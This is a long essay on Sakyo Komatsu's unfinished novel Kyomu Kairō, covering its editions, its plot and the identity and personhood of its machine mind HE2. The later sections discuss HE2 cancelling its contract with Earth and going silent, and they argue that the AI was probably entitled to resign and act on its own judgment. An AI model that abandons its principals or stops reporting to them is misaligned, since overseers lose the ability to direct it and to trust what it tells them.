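# Kyomu Kairō: Sakyo Komatsu's unfinished novel about an artificial existence

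## What is Kyomu Kairō, and how far does its story go?

*Kyomu Kairō* (虚無回廊) is an unfinished science fiction novel by the Japanese writer Sakyo Komatsu (1931–2011). Its protagonist, HE2, is a machine mind with a self of its own, which Komatsu called an "artificial existence" (人工実存, or AE). The scientist Hideo Endō makes HE2 as his double. A probe carries it towards SS, a cylinder two light years long that has suddenly appeared a few light years from Earth. Komatsu started the novel in a magazine in the 1980s. The third volume came out in 2000, and he died without writing an ending.

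Komatsu belonged to the first generation of Japanese science fiction writers after the Second World War. Napier, Tatsumi and colleagues (2002), in *An Interview with Komatsu Sakyô*, count him with Shin'ichi Hoshi and Yasutaka Tsutsui as one of its "Three Greats". He told them that he was fourteen when the war ended and grew up thinking the world might end at any time. Once he had decided to write about serious matters, he said, he took up science fiction "out of necessity". As a schoolboy he read Dante's *Inferno* and asked his physics teacher why Lucifer, falling from heaven, should stop at the centre of the Earth. He studied Italian literature at Kyoto University, where he and the novelist Kazumi Takahashi wrote what he later described as existentialist works. He made his debut in *SF Magazine* in 1962 and became famous with *Japan Sinks* (1973), in which a series of huge earthquakes sinks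 the whole country beneath the sea. Estimates of its sales range from about four million to about five million copies.

The critic Nozomi Ōmori, whom Itakura (2020) interviewed for *Komatsu Sakyō*, finds a "macroscopic viewpoint" throughout this work. In his reading, Komatsu looks at humanity, the Earth and the universe from a great distance and asks what history and civilization amount to from there. SF Encyclopedia's *Komatsu Sakyō* likewise says his most important books centre on the destiny of the universe and humanity's place in it. Of these books, Ōmori chooses *At the End of an Endless Stream*, whose hero flees across a billion years.

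Komatsu also liked to open with the arrival of something vast and unexplained. In the short story "America's Wall" (1977), a white wall of cloud cuts the United States off from the world one Fourth of July. In *The Disappearance of Tokyo* (1985), a sea of cloud closes over the capital. SS is also vast and unexplained, but it stays out among the stars and somebody has to go to it, while the people caught by the clouds have to cope where they are.

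### Editions and titles

The novel first appeared in *SF Adventure* (SFアドベンチャー), a magazine that Tokuma Shoten ran from 1979 to 1993. Tokuma published the first book in 1987, and reference works tend to date the novel from that year. SF Encyclopedia gives the date as 1987. Napier and colleagues, who met Komatsu at his Tokyo office in January 2002, give "1987-" and call the novel unfinished. The open date made sense at the time, since Komatsu was alive and might have continued the novel.

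Not long before, in July 2000, a different publisher, Kadokawa Haruki, had issued a third volume. The blurb preserved in CiNii's record of *虚無回廊* (2000), an entry in Japan's academic library catalogue, announced that the legendary epic had "at last resumed". Producers at the Tokyo radio station Bunka Hōsō, who are making a documentary about the novel, describe the current paperback as a reissue of a publication from 2000, in 文化放送's *２０２７年１月３日放送 「小松左京クロニクル 『虚無回廊』特番」のお知らせ* (2026). That date fits the Kadokawa Haruki edition, but the story itself is at least thirteen years older.

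Komatsu died on 26 July 2011. That November, Tokuma published Komatsu's *虚無回廊* (2011) as a single 405-page book, with no part number in the title. Tokuma's e-book, released on 28 February 2020, reproduces the magazine pages of the first instalment, with Naoyuki Katō's illustrations, along with two pictures by the painter Noriyoshi Ōrai and some of Komatsu's handwritten manuscript.

Kadokawa Haruki published the newest edition on 15 October 2026, combining parts I, II and III in one 672-page paperback priced at 1,800 yen before tax. It ends with a conversation between Komatsu and the science fiction writer Akira Hori, a commentary by the novelist Hideaki Sena, and a report by Komatsu's second son, Sanemori Komatsu (小松実盛), on what might have come next. *小松左京の遺作『虚無回廊』、I・II・IIIを一冊にまとめた合本版文庫が刊行 10月15日発売* (2026), from the science fiction news site VG+, describes the paperback as bringing together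 a work previously divided among three books. That seems right for the pocket format, though Tokuma had already sold the novel as one larger volume fifteen years earlier.

English-language writers have never settled on a translation of the title. SF Encyclopedia uses "Gallery of Nothingness", Napier and colleagues use "Galleries of Emptiness", and "Corridor of the Void" is just as defensible. *Kyomu* (虚無) means nothingness, emptiness or the void, and is also the word in the Japanese term for nihilism. *Kairō* (回廊) is a corridor or gallery, especially the roofed kind around a temple courtyard, so an English reader might also think of a cloister. Japanese nouns do not usually mark the plural, so both "gallery" and "galleries" are possible. The choice matters a little, because a corridor leads somewhere while a cloister brings the walker back to the start, and the Japanese word allows for both.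 The producers at Bunka Hōsō leave the title's meaning open, asking what the "void" and the "corridor" are.

*Kyomu Kairō* appears to have no English translation. SF Encyclopedia, which records translators and English titles where they exist, lists none for this novel and notes that English publishers have rarely published Komatsu. Even *Japan Sinks* appeared in English only in a heavily cut version. Readers who don't know Japanese therefore have to rely on summaries, most of which retell the opening.

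### The story

SS appears suddenly, 5.8 light years from Earth, about as far away as Barnard's Star, the Sun's nearest neighbour after the Alpha Centauri system. SF Encyclopedia expands the initials as "super-structure". It is a cylinder 2 light years long and 1.2 light years in diameter, with a volume of about 2.3 cubic light years. Its diameter is more than 1,200 times that of Neptune's orbit.

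Numbers like these were part of how Komatsu worked. The producers at Bunka Hōsō describe his method as piling up small truths in order to tell one big lie, and they mention that he even calculated the mass of the Japanese archipelago for *Japan Sinks*. If SS were a hollow steel shell one metre thick, it would have a mass of about three and a half million Suns, not far short of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. No known material could hold such a shape. The dimensions therefore imply that SS is either not ordinary matter or the work of someone who can do things with matter that humans cannot.

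People on Earth want to know what it is, but the journey would take them decades. An exploration project forms around Endō, who has spent ten years developing HE2. The planners send the AE instead of a human crew.

In the publisher's outline, which VG+ reprints, Endō then dies suddenly and the signals from the probe stop. The producers at Bunka Hōsō describe the same part of the story from HE2's side. HE2 learns that Endō is dead, cancels its contract with Earth and sets out to explore SS on its own account. The two versions are compatible, so the silence that looks like an accident from Earth may be HE2's decision, though this isn't explicit in either version.

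The distance makes the episode even odder. If messages travel at the speed of light, one sent from near SS takes nearly six years to reach home, and getting a reply takes nearly twelve. HE2 could have been working alone for years before anyone at home noticed that the probe had gone quiet. News of Endō's death would also be nearly six years old when it reached HE2.

HE2 continues, using six "virtual personalities" to explore. It eventually becomes clear that several intelligent species have also come and are trying to contact SS. The publisher's outline ends with this discovery.

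Much of the novel must lie beyond that point. The producers at Bunka Hōsō call HE2's break with Earth "still the prologue" and say that all sorts of stories then unfold in space before the magazine serial breaks off. The best guide to where the plot goes in the later volumes is a passage from Sanemori Komatsu's report, quoted by VG+. He describes *Kyomu Kairō* as a grand story of communication with the many kinds of intelligent beings that SS has drawn from all over the universe, with SS itself, and with whatever stands behind it. He asks whether life from Earth could, for the first time, hold a conversation with a wholly different intelligence, and whether the two could feel anything for each other.

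This is an heir's reading of the book, and it goes further than the publisher's outline in two respects. The first is that the visitors come from "all over the universe". An object that had only just appeared could not have attracted them within a few decades if neither they nor the news travelled faster than light. If the phrase is meant literally, either SS existed somewhere else before it appeared near the Sun, or some of the visitors can travel much faster than Endō's probe. In either case, the human expedition would be arriving late at something old.

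His description also makes SS a participant in the conversation, whereas the publisher's outline presents it as something to investigate, a "mysterious giant object". If SS has a mind that extends through the whole cylinder, a single thought would take two years to travel from end to end, unless signals within SS can travel faster than light. HE2 might be better able than any human to wait for the reply, since SF Encyclopedia describes the AE as immortal.

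The published descriptions give conflicting hints about whether anyone made SS, and if so, who. "Super-structure" suggests a built thing, but the blurb for the third volume, in CiNii's record, uses *tentai* (天体), the ordinary word for a heavenly body such as a star or planet. In the same blurb, Kadokawa Haruki promised that HE2's exploration would uncover astonishing facts and come close to the root of the universe, though a blurb for a continuing serial would be expected to promise revelations without giving them away. The 2026 outline is just as broad, listing the book's subjects as life, evolution, existence, intelligence and the past and future of the universe. Sanemori Komatsu comes closest to describing an origin when he refers to something behind SS, but he does not say what it is.

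None of the accounts describes the inside of the cylinder either, or the last scene Komatsu published. They agree on events up to the point where HE2 is at work on SS and no longer answers to Earth, while other intelligent species are also approaching the object.

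## What is an artificial existence, and why send one to the stars?

The Japanese term for artificial intelligence is *jinkō chinō* (人工知能). Komatsu kept *jinkō*, "artificial", but replaced *chinō*, "intelligence", with *jitsuzon*, the word Japanese philosophers use for existence in the existentialist sense. "Intelligence" would have been the obvious choice in the 1980s, when the Japanese government was funding the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that would reason by logic. A novelist who only wanted a more intelligent computer could have imagined that project succeeding.

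The radio producers at Bunka Hōsō describe the AE in their plot summary as an AI with a self (*jiga*, 自我), but elsewhere in the same announcement they call it a being that surpasses AI. The two descriptions are compatible if having a self is how the AE surpasses AI. According to SF Encyclopedia, HE2 came out of an AI laboratory, so in the story AE technology presumably grew from AI. The publisher's outline, in VG+, adds that HE2 has a will of its own.

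A machine could be very clever without having a self or a will. A chess program can beat any human player, but it doesn't decide to play, and it would lose nothing if chess disappeared. Somebody else supplies the problem and the reason for solving it. HE2 loses that person when Endō dies. A pure problem-solver would then stop or continue with its last instruction. HE2 cancels its contract with Earth but continues the job anyway, so it seems to have considered whether to do it, and for whom.

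### Jitsuzon

The ordinary Japanese word for existence is *sonzai* (存在), which applies to a stone as well as a person. *Jitsuzon* is narrower, and is usually explained through Jean-Paul Sartre's claim that existence precedes essence. In a 1945 lecture, *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre illustrated the claim with a paper-knife. A craftsman knows what the knife is for and how to produce it before he makes it, so its essence, meaning its design and purpose, comes before its existence. Sartre was an atheist and thought that nobody had designed human beings. People exist first, then make themselves into something through what they choose. They can't avoid choosing, because refusing to choose is also a choice.

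By this standard HE2 should count as a paper-knife, since Endō designed it, the planners had a purpose for it, and it was modeled on a man who already had a character. "Artificial existence" is therefore close to a contradiction in terms, and Komatsu knew enough existentialism to see that. The plot suggests a way to resolve the contradiction. Unlike Sartre's human being, HE2 had a maker, but it outlives him and must then decide for itself what it is for.

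HE2 can be free in Sartre's sense even though it goes on exploring SS, as Endō built it to do, and presumably got its curiosity from him too. Sartre held that people have a body, a past and a temperament they didn't choose, and that their freedom lies in what they do about them. HE2 continues the task it was given, but no longer on Endō's behalf.

### Komatsu's existentialism

Komatsu had been interested in these ideas since his youth. Xu Yi (2021), in the Kobe University thesis *小松左京研究* ("A Study of Sakyo Komatsu"), describes him at university as steeped in communism and existentialism, and wavering between fantasy and literature. He drew science fiction comics under the pen name Minoru Mori and published serious fiction in small literary magazines under his real name, Minoru Komatsu. Komatsu told Napier and colleagues that he had read Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* even earlier,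 in middle school, and was struck by the Grand Inquisitor's interrogation of Jesus. The Inquisitor complains that freedom is more than most people can bear.

In 1956 Komatsu and Kazumi Takahashi founded a magazine, *Taiwa* ("Dialogue"), with other friends from Kyoto. According to the critic Takayuki Tatsumi, one of the interviewers, two of Komatsu's essays from 1956 and 1958 argue that philosophy had split into science and literature since 1900 and that the two had to work together again. Komatsu's proposed method was Edmund Husserl's phenomenology, the close description of how things appear to a conscious mind. An AE is a good device for a writer with this ambition because Endō has to build what philosophers only describe.

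Xu gives most attention to a 1964 essay, "The Spatial Civilization of the Ruins" (廃墟の空間文明). In it Komatsu writes that 6 August and 15 August 1945, the days of the Hiroshima bomb and the surrender broadcast, are still the present for him. He says a clock broke inside him when a barely audible voice on the radio turned the battlefield into a ruin. He calls this an "encounter", in the existentialist manner, and adds that a part of him has fallen through a crack in history and still lives there, in a space without time.

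The essay describes this space almost as a physicist might. The space has no value or meaning, so everything in it ranks equally, whether it happened, could have happened or could never have happened. "Fact" becomes the same as *kyomu*, the void, a word Komatsu used in the title of his novel more than twenty years later. Past and future are only points on a line, and a writer can cut out one stretch and lay it over another. Xu sees this as the origin of Komatsu's parallel worlds, such as the one in "Pacem in Terris", where the war continues after August 1945.

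Komatsu writes that once everything else has lost its meaning, human consciousness comes into view among the ruins, bound to the world but wholly unlike the things in it, an exile among them. Xu connects this with existentialist anxiety and emphasises that Komatsu treats it as a starting point. A person who has seen the ruins can still return to history and society and make something of themselves there.

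Komatsu was writing about the war, so one shared word is thin evidence of a two-decade plan to put HE2 in the same position, as a lone consciousness facing an object to which no human meaning applies. But it does make it likely that *kyomu* meant more to him than empty space. He also stayed attached to *jitsuzon*. His 2008 autobiography, published when he was seventy-seven, is subtitled *Jitsuzon wo Motomete*. SF Encyclopedia translates this as "Concerning Existence", but *motomete* means "seeking", so "In Search of Existence" is closer.

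### How Endō made HE2

The publisher's outline calls Endō a researcher in AE, which suggests a field of research and not just one invention. He worked on HE2 for ten years, but the published outlines don't specify whether he put memories, character or habits of thought into it, and they mention no collaborator or earlier AE. The novel is more than 600 pages long and may include details that a few paragraphs of summary leave out. "HE" is presumably Hideo Endō's initials in Western order, and the "2" could mean either a second Endō or a second model.

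Endō could have done this in very different ways. He could have scanned the structure of his brain, down to the connections between the cells, and run a working model of it on a computer. The copy would wake up with everything he remembered, including things he had never told anyone, and its makers wouldn't need to understand how most of it worked. Alternatively, he could have taught a machine from his diaries, letters, recordings and years of conversation. That machine would know what he had written down or said and would have to guess the rest. Or he could have built a new mind with his temperament and ways of reasoning, but with its own memories, starting from the day he switched it on.

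The wording of the summaries suggests that HE2 was built rather than copied. Bunka Hōsō uses the verb *kaihatsu suru*, "develop", which Japanese speakers use for new drugs and cars. Ten years of development sounds more like designing or teaching a mind than copying one, although perfecting a scanner might take ten years too. Both summaries call HE2 Endō's *bunshin* (分身), literally "divided body", meaning an alter ego or double. That would suit an exact copy, but the publisher writes something like "what one might call his *bunshin*", which is an odd hedge if HE2 has the man's whole brain.

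However, Bunka Hōsō's announcement describes Endō as HE2's *shukushu* (宿主), a biological term for the host of a parasite. Taken literally, the word would mean that HE2 lived in Endō before it lived in the probe, which sounds much more like a scan. But the announcement also misprints the novel's title in one place as *Kyomu Kūkan* ("Void Space"), so a single word in it is weak evidence.

On balance, HE2 looks like a new mind that Endō modelled on himself, with an unknown amount of his memory in it. A scene in the novel in which Endō is scanned would overturn this reading, and one in which HE2 remembers Endō's childhood as its own would at least weaken it. An "uploaded mind" is a mind copied from a particular human being onto a machine. The term fits a scanned mind exactly and a mind taught from records only loosely, though the fit improves as the records get fuller. It is the wrong term for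 a new mind with Endō's temperament, because resembling him doesn't make it a copy. Whether even a perfect copy would *be* Endō is a separate question.

### The six virtual personalities

In the publisher's outline, HE2 "makes full use of" (*kushi suru*, 駆使する) its six virtual personalities, or VPs. People usually use this verb for tools and skills, so the VPs sound like HE2's instruments rather than its shipmates. The noun, *kasō jinkaku* (仮想人格), is less clear. *Jinkaku* (人格) can mean a personality or a person in the moral sense, so the VPs might be six roles that HE2 plays or six individuals who share its hardware. The outline doesn't give their names or duties.

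*Kasō*, "virtual", is also a computing term. A virtual machine is a computer simulated by another computer. It behaves as though it had its own hardware, but the host controls its memory, its processing time and when it shuts down. If the VPs work in a similar way, which is a guess, each could follow its own line of inquiry and form its own opinions while HE2 stayed in charge. This would be useful to an explorer with no colleagues. One VP could study the cylinder while another worked out how to address the other visitors. They could also disagree with each other, which is hard for a solitary mind to do honestly.

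HE2 may also have a literary source. Komatsu wrote his university thesis on the Italian playwright Luigi Pirandello, as Napier and colleagues mention. In Pirandello's best-known play, *Six Characters in Search of an Author* (1921), six characters abandoned by the writer who invented them walk into a theatre and ask for someone to stage their story. HE2 has six personalities, and its own author is dead. Six is a common number, and Komatsu never mentions the play in the interview, but he almost certainly noticed the resemblance.

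### Distance and delay

The planners send a mind because of the distance. At 5.8 light years, sending a question from Earth and getting an answer takes 11.6 years. If the cylinder points away from the Sun, a probe at its far end would be 7.8 light years away, and the exchange would take 15.6 years.

Getting there takes longer still. The summaries give no speed for the probe, but at a tenth of the speed of light, more than 1,700 times as fast as Voyager 1, it would take 58 years to arrive, which agrees with Bunka Hōsō's "decades". The first picture would reach Earth almost 64 years after launch. If someone noticed something strange in it and asked for a closer look, the second picture would arrive in the 76th year. A scientist who was 35 at the launch would be nearly 99 when the first picture arrived and 110 when the second did.

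A human crew would fare no better. People who left at twenty-five would be eighty-three on arrival, and relativity would reduce their ageing by only about three and a half months. A faster ship would shorten the trip but take far more energy. Even at a tenth of light speed, every kilogram on board has as much kinetic energy as about seven Hiroshima bombs release, and the ship has to shed all of it to stop. A crew also needs shielding against radiation and, unlike HE2, decades of food and air or the machinery to recycle them.

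The probe must be autonomous because nobody can steer it from Earth or travel with it, but this alone doesn't explain why it needs a self. Mars rovers already have some autonomy because a radio signal takes between three and twenty-two minutes to reach them. They find their own way around rocks, while scientists on Earth decide which rocks to visit. With good enough instructions, a problem-solving machine might have managed a long trip to an ordinary star.

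SS is harder because nobody knows what it is, so nobody can say in advance what a successful mission would look like. Suppose the probe arrives and finds another species' craft already approaching the cylinder. It could send a greeting, hide, or wait and watch. Asking Earth takes 11.6 years, and by then the other visitors may have left or decided how to treat the probe. Any rule on board was written 58 years earlier by people who had no idea there would be other visitors. Something on the probe has to judge what matters, and it needs some basis for doing so.

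Endō's double is a reasonable answer to this problem, because if the planners can't give orders, they can at least send someone whose judgement they know. But the double can decide the mission's purpose, so it could decide that the mission should no longer serve Earth.

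## Is HE2 Endō, and is it a person?

Bunka Hōsō's announcement covers HE2's break with Earth in one sentence, without quoting HE2 or explaining what the contract required. That sentence mentions the news of Endō's death just before HE2 cancels the contract. The news presumably prompts the cancellation, but HE2's motive could be grief, a sense of release or distrust of whoever took over from Endō. The outline in VG+ mentions no contract. It describes a plan that seemed to have failed and an AE that was still exploring SS "of its own will".

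Whether HE2 broke its word depends partly on whether it is Endō and whether it is a person. If it is Endō, then Endō's promises are its own, but if it isn't a person, it couldn't have made a promise. The philosophers John Locke, Derek Parfit and Daniel Dennett offer tests for both questions, but neither account of the novel mentions them. Applying their tests to HE2 is analysis from outside the novel, and Komatsu may have seen the matter differently.

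### One Endō or two?

HE2 is probably a new mind that Endō modelled on his own. The case that HE2 is Endō would be strongest if Endō had copied his whole mind, including his memories. When the copy woke up, two beings would then remember going to bed as Endō. One would have his body and stay on Earth, and the other would leave on the probe.

The man on Earth and HE2 may be exactly alike that morning, but two new coins from the same die are also exactly alike, and they are still two coins. Philosophers call being one and the same individual "numerical identity". If A is B in this sense, and B is C, then A is C. So if the man on Earth and HE2 are both the Endō who went to bed, then the man on Earth is HE2. But the man on Earth dies and HE2 does not, so at least one of them is not that Endō. Hardly anyone would say that the man who stayed at home in his own body wasn't Endō, so HE2 must be somebody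 else.

David Lewis found a way around part of this in "Survival and Identity" (1976). He thought two people could share a stretch of life before separating, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On his view, Endō's body held two people all along, and nobody could tell them apart until the copying. HE2 would then be right to remember Endō's childhood as its own, but it still wouldn't be the man who died, because the two were different people even while they shared a life.

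### Can Endō's death make HE2 Endō?

Another way to save the identity claim is to say that a copy is the original only if it has no rival. Robert Nozick defended a theory of this kind in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), arguing that a later being is you if it continues you closely enough and more closely than anything else does. While Endō is alive, he continues his earlier self much more closely than HE2 does. Once he dies, HE2 is the only candidate left, so it might seem to become Endō by default.

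On this theory, HE2 is not Endō the day before Endō's death, because Endō is alive on Earth, but is supposed to be Endō the day after. Yet HE2 is surely the same individual on both days, since nothing on the probe has changed. If it is Endō on the second day, it was Endō on the first, which contradicts the theory. To avoid the contradiction, a defender of the theory would have to say that HE2 ceased to exist when Endō died and that Endō took its place, with the same thoughts and hardware. Bernard Williams made the underlying objection in the 1950s when he argued that whether one being is the same as another should depend on those two and not on what happens to a third.

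The distance makes things worse, because near SS, HE2 would have been Endō for nearly six years before the news of Endō's death arrived. There is also no single correct answer to what HE2 was doing when Endō died, because in relativity observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. If the probe were still travelling at a tenth of the speed of light and had almost reached SS, the moment in HE2's life that coincided with Endō's death would differ by about seven months between clocks synchronised with Earth and clocks synchronised with the probe. It is hard to believe that HE2's identity was undecided for those seven months.

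A stricter version avoids all this by holding that a copy that has ever had a rival can never be the original. HE2 then remains somebody else even after Endō dies.

### Parfit and the replica on Mars

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that psychological continuity, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. This continuity consists of overlapping links of memory, character and intention between a mind at different times, and these links can branch. In his view, if Endō's mind continues in two places, he has lost nothing that matters, even though he can't be identical with both results.

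One of Parfit's imaginary cases closely resembles Komatsu's plot. A machine scans Parfit on Earth and builds a replica of him on Mars, but it leaves him with a damaged heart and only a few days to live. He talks to the replica, who promises to look after his family and finish his book. Parfit thought he should regard dying while his replica lives on as about as good as ordinary survival, although the replica would not be him. The replica will not remember Parfit's last few days on Earth, but he considered this no great loss, since some sleeping pills also erase the memory of the last half-hour before sleep.

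Endō's position is worse than that. HE2 has no memory of anything he lived through after the copying, which could be years, and it is changing too. If HE2 is a new mind modelled on his, many of the memory links never existed. Parfit did not require any particular method of copying, so a machine taught from diaries could qualify if enough of the links held. For a strong connection, he required at least half as many direct links as hold from one day to the next in an ordinary life. HE2 has Endō's project and probably his temperament, but neither account describes it as having any of his memories.

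The break is evidence against the idea that HE2 becomes Endō. If HE2 believed it was Endō, it would take the news from Earth to mean that its old body had died. That might upset it, but would hardly be a reason to cancel a contract it had made and could still fulfil. HE2 seems to treat the death as another person's. It could be wrong about that, as people are often wrong about themselves, and a line in which HE2 calls itself Endō would weaken the inference.

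Parfit's view fits the events better, since it allows HE2 to be somebody else and still be a partial survival of Endō. But the events would look the same if HE2 were a new individual who took after its maker, as a daughter might carry on her father's research. Parfit's view does offer a reason why Endō might have been comforted by HE2's survival, though how much comfort he should have taken depends on how much of himself he put into HE2.

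### Is HE2 a person?

HE2 doesn't have to be Endō to be a person. Locke distinguished a man from a person in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. A man, he thought, is a living animal of a certain shape, whereas a person is "a thinking intelligent being" that can reflect and can recognise itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. HE2 is plainly not a man, but its actions require the kind of self-recognition Locke had in mind. To cancel a contract, it has to recognise itself as the party bound by it, and to choose what to do next, it has to think of itself as the one who will do it.

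HE2's behaviour, as the plot summaries describe it, doesn't prove that it recognises itself. Trading software can cancel orders without any self-recognition because a programmer has written in a condition for doing so, and Endō could have written in a condition about his own death. But in fiction the author can decide what a character's inner life is like, and Bunka Hōsō's description of the AE as an AI with a self suggests that Komatsu did so.

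Locke also called "person" a forensic term, meaning one used in courts and in assigning praise and blame. It applies to beings that can understand a law and can be happy or miserable, because punishing anything else is pointless. HE2 seems able to understand an obligation. It is less clear whether it can be miserable, and the scene in which it hears about Endō's death would be the scene to check.

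Dennett's "Conditions of Personhood" (1976) is more demanding and lists six conditions. A person is rational and has beliefs, desires and other mental states that explain its behaviour. Others treat it as a person, and it can treat them the same way in return. It can also communicate in language and be conscious of itself in a special sense that Dennett connects with asking oneself for reasons.

The contract is the best evidence that HE2 meets most of these. Two parties can only make an agreement if each expects the other to understand it and act on it, and each knows that the other expects this. The planners must have treated HE2 as a being that could make a promise, and HE2 must have seen them as beings that could accept one. In the passage that VG+ quotes, Sanemori Komatsu asks whether AI is only a tool or a form of intelligence unlike that of living things. People don't make contracts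 with tools, so if the contract was real, the people who sent HE2 had already decided that it was more than a tool. However, Endō may have signed for HE2, or "contract" may be the radio producers' word for a set of instructions.

Dennett's last condition is that a person can step back from its desires and argue with itself about whether to act on them, as it would argue with someone else. HE2 was built to explore SS, so its wish to do so is little evidence that it meets this condition. It would be better evidence if HE2 asked, after Endō's death, whether it still had a reason to go on. Neither account describes such a scene, though the phrase "of its own will" hints at one.

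Dennett didn't think that meeting all six conditions would settle the matter. In his view "person" is partly an ideal that human beings also fall short of, and there is no natural passing grade. His condition about how others treat a being is also hard to apply here. People on Earth probably mistake HE2's break for a broken transmitter, so they may stop thinking of HE2 as somebody just when it gives them the best reason to do so. It would be strange if HE2 lost its personhood because of a misunderstanding 5.8 light years away. A more sensible reading of the condition is that others would be right to treat HE2 as a person if they knew what it had done.

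### Do the six personalities count separately?

Locke also imagined two streams of consciousness in one body, one active by day and the other by night, with no memories in common. He thought they would be two persons. By that test, the number of persons on the probe depends on how HE2's six virtual personalities (VPs) divide their memories. If HE2 remembers everything a VP does as its own action, the VP is a role. If a VP has experiences that HE2 can learn about only by asking, there is a good case for counting it as a separate person.

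Dennett's conditions suggest checking whether the VPs disagree with HE2. A VP that could refuse a task and give its reasons would have a strong claim to being a person, whereas one that only voiced HE2's own doubts would be part of HE2's own deliberation. The publisher's outline attributes the will to HE2 alone, which is some evidence that the VPs are roles rather than persons, but an outline might well describe a captain and crew the same way, even though the crew are people too.

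If the VPs count separately, HE2's position becomes awkward. It has claimed the right to leave the people who made it and put it to work. The VPs could claim the same right against HE2, but they can't leave because it controls the hardware they run on. Neither account suggests that HE2 asked them before it cut ties with Earth.

### What did HE2 owe?

HE2's defenders can say that it owed the mission to Endō, because he made it and led the project, and it was his double. If it made its promise to him, the obligation ended when he died. Similarly, under Japan's Civil Code, an agreement to handle another person's affairs normally ends if either party dies.

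Bunka Hōsō's wording doesn't fit this. The producers call it a contract with Earth (*chikyū to no keiyaku*), not with Endō, and they write that HE2 cancelled it. The verb, *haki suru* (破棄する), is the one Japanese speakers use for tearing up a treaty or breaking off an engagement. If the contract had already ended, HE2 would have had nothing to cancel. The wording therefore gives some support to those who say that Earth was still a party, but it is only one sentence by people summarising a long novel for a radio audience, and the terms of the contract could show otherwise.

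Endō's death did not reduce Earth's interest in knowing what SS was. Earth had presumably paid for the probe and waited years for an answer, and it had no other explorer near SS.

Even a promise made only to Endō might still bind HE2 after his death. Parfit tells a story about a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. Because he fears that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks her later. When he does ask in middle age, she may feel that she can't agree, because only the young man she promised could have released her, and he no longer exists. On this reasoning, Endō's death doesn't free HE2, because only Endō could have released it from the promise.

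A better defence is that HE2 had a right to resign. The Civil Code lets either side end an arrangement of this kind at any time, though a party that does so at a bad moment may have to pay compensation. If a job is contracted for more than five years, either side can also end it after five. HE2's case for such a right is stronger than any human employee's, because it can't have had much choice about taking a job it was built for, and because it doesn't age and could otherwise be bound for ever. The planners can't easily object, since they should have expected that HE2 might leave if it was a person, and had no contract with it if it wasn't.

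HE2 was probably entitled to stop working for Earth, but it should at least have told people there that it was leaving, so that they could stop waiting and decide whether to send something else. It could also have kept sending what it found, which would have taken little effort. Neither account makes clear whether HE2 sent a last message, but if it left without a word, it treated the people on Earth badly. If the exploration of SS began only after the break, as Bunka Hōsō says, Earth may have received nothing from SS at all.

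### Why a copy might not obey

The planners had some reason to trust HE2, since they knew Endō and it resembled him. But Endō was a scientist with ideas of his own, and a faithful copy would be just as independent. In HE2's place, Endō himself might have acted on his own judgment. His colleagues had never seen him alone beside an alien object, years away from anyone who could challenge him.

Copying also changes what some of Endō's wishes are about. If Endō, on Earth, thinks "I want to find out what SS is," he gets his wish only if HE2 reports back. When HE2 has the same thought, "I" means HE2, which can satisfy the wish by going to look, whether or not it sends a report. As one would expect from this, HE2 keeps exploring and stops answering, and it would have done so even if the copying had been perfect.

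To get the reports, Endō would have had to give HE2 a wish for *Earth* to find out, strong enough to outlast him. He may not have felt that wish strongly himself. While he was alive and on Earth, whenever he found something out, Earth did too, so neither he nor his colleagues needed to ask which one he cared about.

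## Why was the novel never finished, and what have others made of it?

Komatsu never wrote the ending, which leaves matters between HE2 and Earth unresolved. The producers at Bunka Hōsō say only that the magazine serial ended "for various reasons". Their word for its end, *uchikiri* (打ち切り), usually means that an editor or broadcaster cut a series short, not that the author gave up on it. They may be using the word loosely, but if not, at least one of the reasons lay with the magazine.

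*SF Adventure* closed in 1993, which would have ended any serial still running in it. Komatsu also had other work. He told Napier and colleagues that television documentaries about great rivers took him to the Yellow River in 1985, the Volga in 1986 and the Mississippi in 1987, the year the novel's first volume came out. He then helped plan the 1990 garden exposition in Osaka, and after the Kobe earthquake of January 1995 he spent much of a year writing about the disaster for the *Mainichi* newspaper. Xu finds that his books cluster in the 1960s and 1970s, so his most productive period was already over.

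All this could explain a long pause, but not why he stopped again after July 2000, when Kadokawa Haruki advertised the third volume as a resumption. He had a publisher and lived another eleven years. By January 2002 he also had a quarterly, *Komatsu Sakyō Magazine*, where he could presumably have run new instalments, but he was drawing manga for it instead. He was seventy and may not have had the strength for another long stretch of fiction. The book may also have become too hard to finish, because anyone who ends it has to explain what SS is, or find a good reason not to, after a publisher has promised readers the root of the universe.

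Komatsu's own explanation is most likely to be in his dialogue with Akira Hori in the 2026 paperback or in the second part of his autobiography, which is an interview. Hori writes physics-heavy science fiction, so he was well placed to discuss SS. Yoshirō Sawada (2011), who conducted the autobiography interview, wrote about the experience in the quarterly three months after Komatsu's death. Neither Bunka Hōsō nor VG+ repeats anything Komatsu said about SS or the ending in these conversations. Komatsu doesn't mention either subject in his interview with Napier and colleagues.

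### Guesses about the ending

Bunka Hōsō's producers write that Komatsu's death left the ending to later generations, but this doesn't mean that he asked anyone to finish the novel.

Sanemori Komatsu's view that the novel is about communication suggests an ending in which HE2 and SS, or whatever is behind SS, either come to understand each other or fail to. Komatsu would have known of stories that end in failure. Arthur C. Clarke, whom he brought to a symposium in Japan in 1970 and interviewed by satellite in 1991, published *Rendezvous with Rama* in 1973. In it, a human crew explores an alien cylinder about fifty kilometres long as it passes through the solar system, and the cylinder leaves without explanation. Komatsu also tried to bring Stanisław Lem to the symposium. In Lem's *Solaris* (1961), scientists study a planet-wide ocean for generations and never manage to converse with it.

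Sakyo Komatsu could have followed either writer or set out to answer them. If SS draws visitors to it, as Sanemori Komatsu writes, it may be less indifferent than Clarke's cylinder, and a silent departure would be a slightly odd ending. This is weak evidence, because something can attract visitors without caring about them.

### Critics and novelists

The critic Tetsuya Miyazaki (2020), in *Now is the Time to Reread Sakyo Komatsu*, treats the novel as part of a single philosophy that runs through all of Komatsu's fiction. He first presented this view on the NHK television series *100 Minutes on a Famous Book*. According to CiNii's record of the accompanying text, the broadcasts aired in July 2019 and the subtitle was "Mythology in an Age Without 'God'". The programme won a Seiun Award, the Japanese counterpart of the Hugo.

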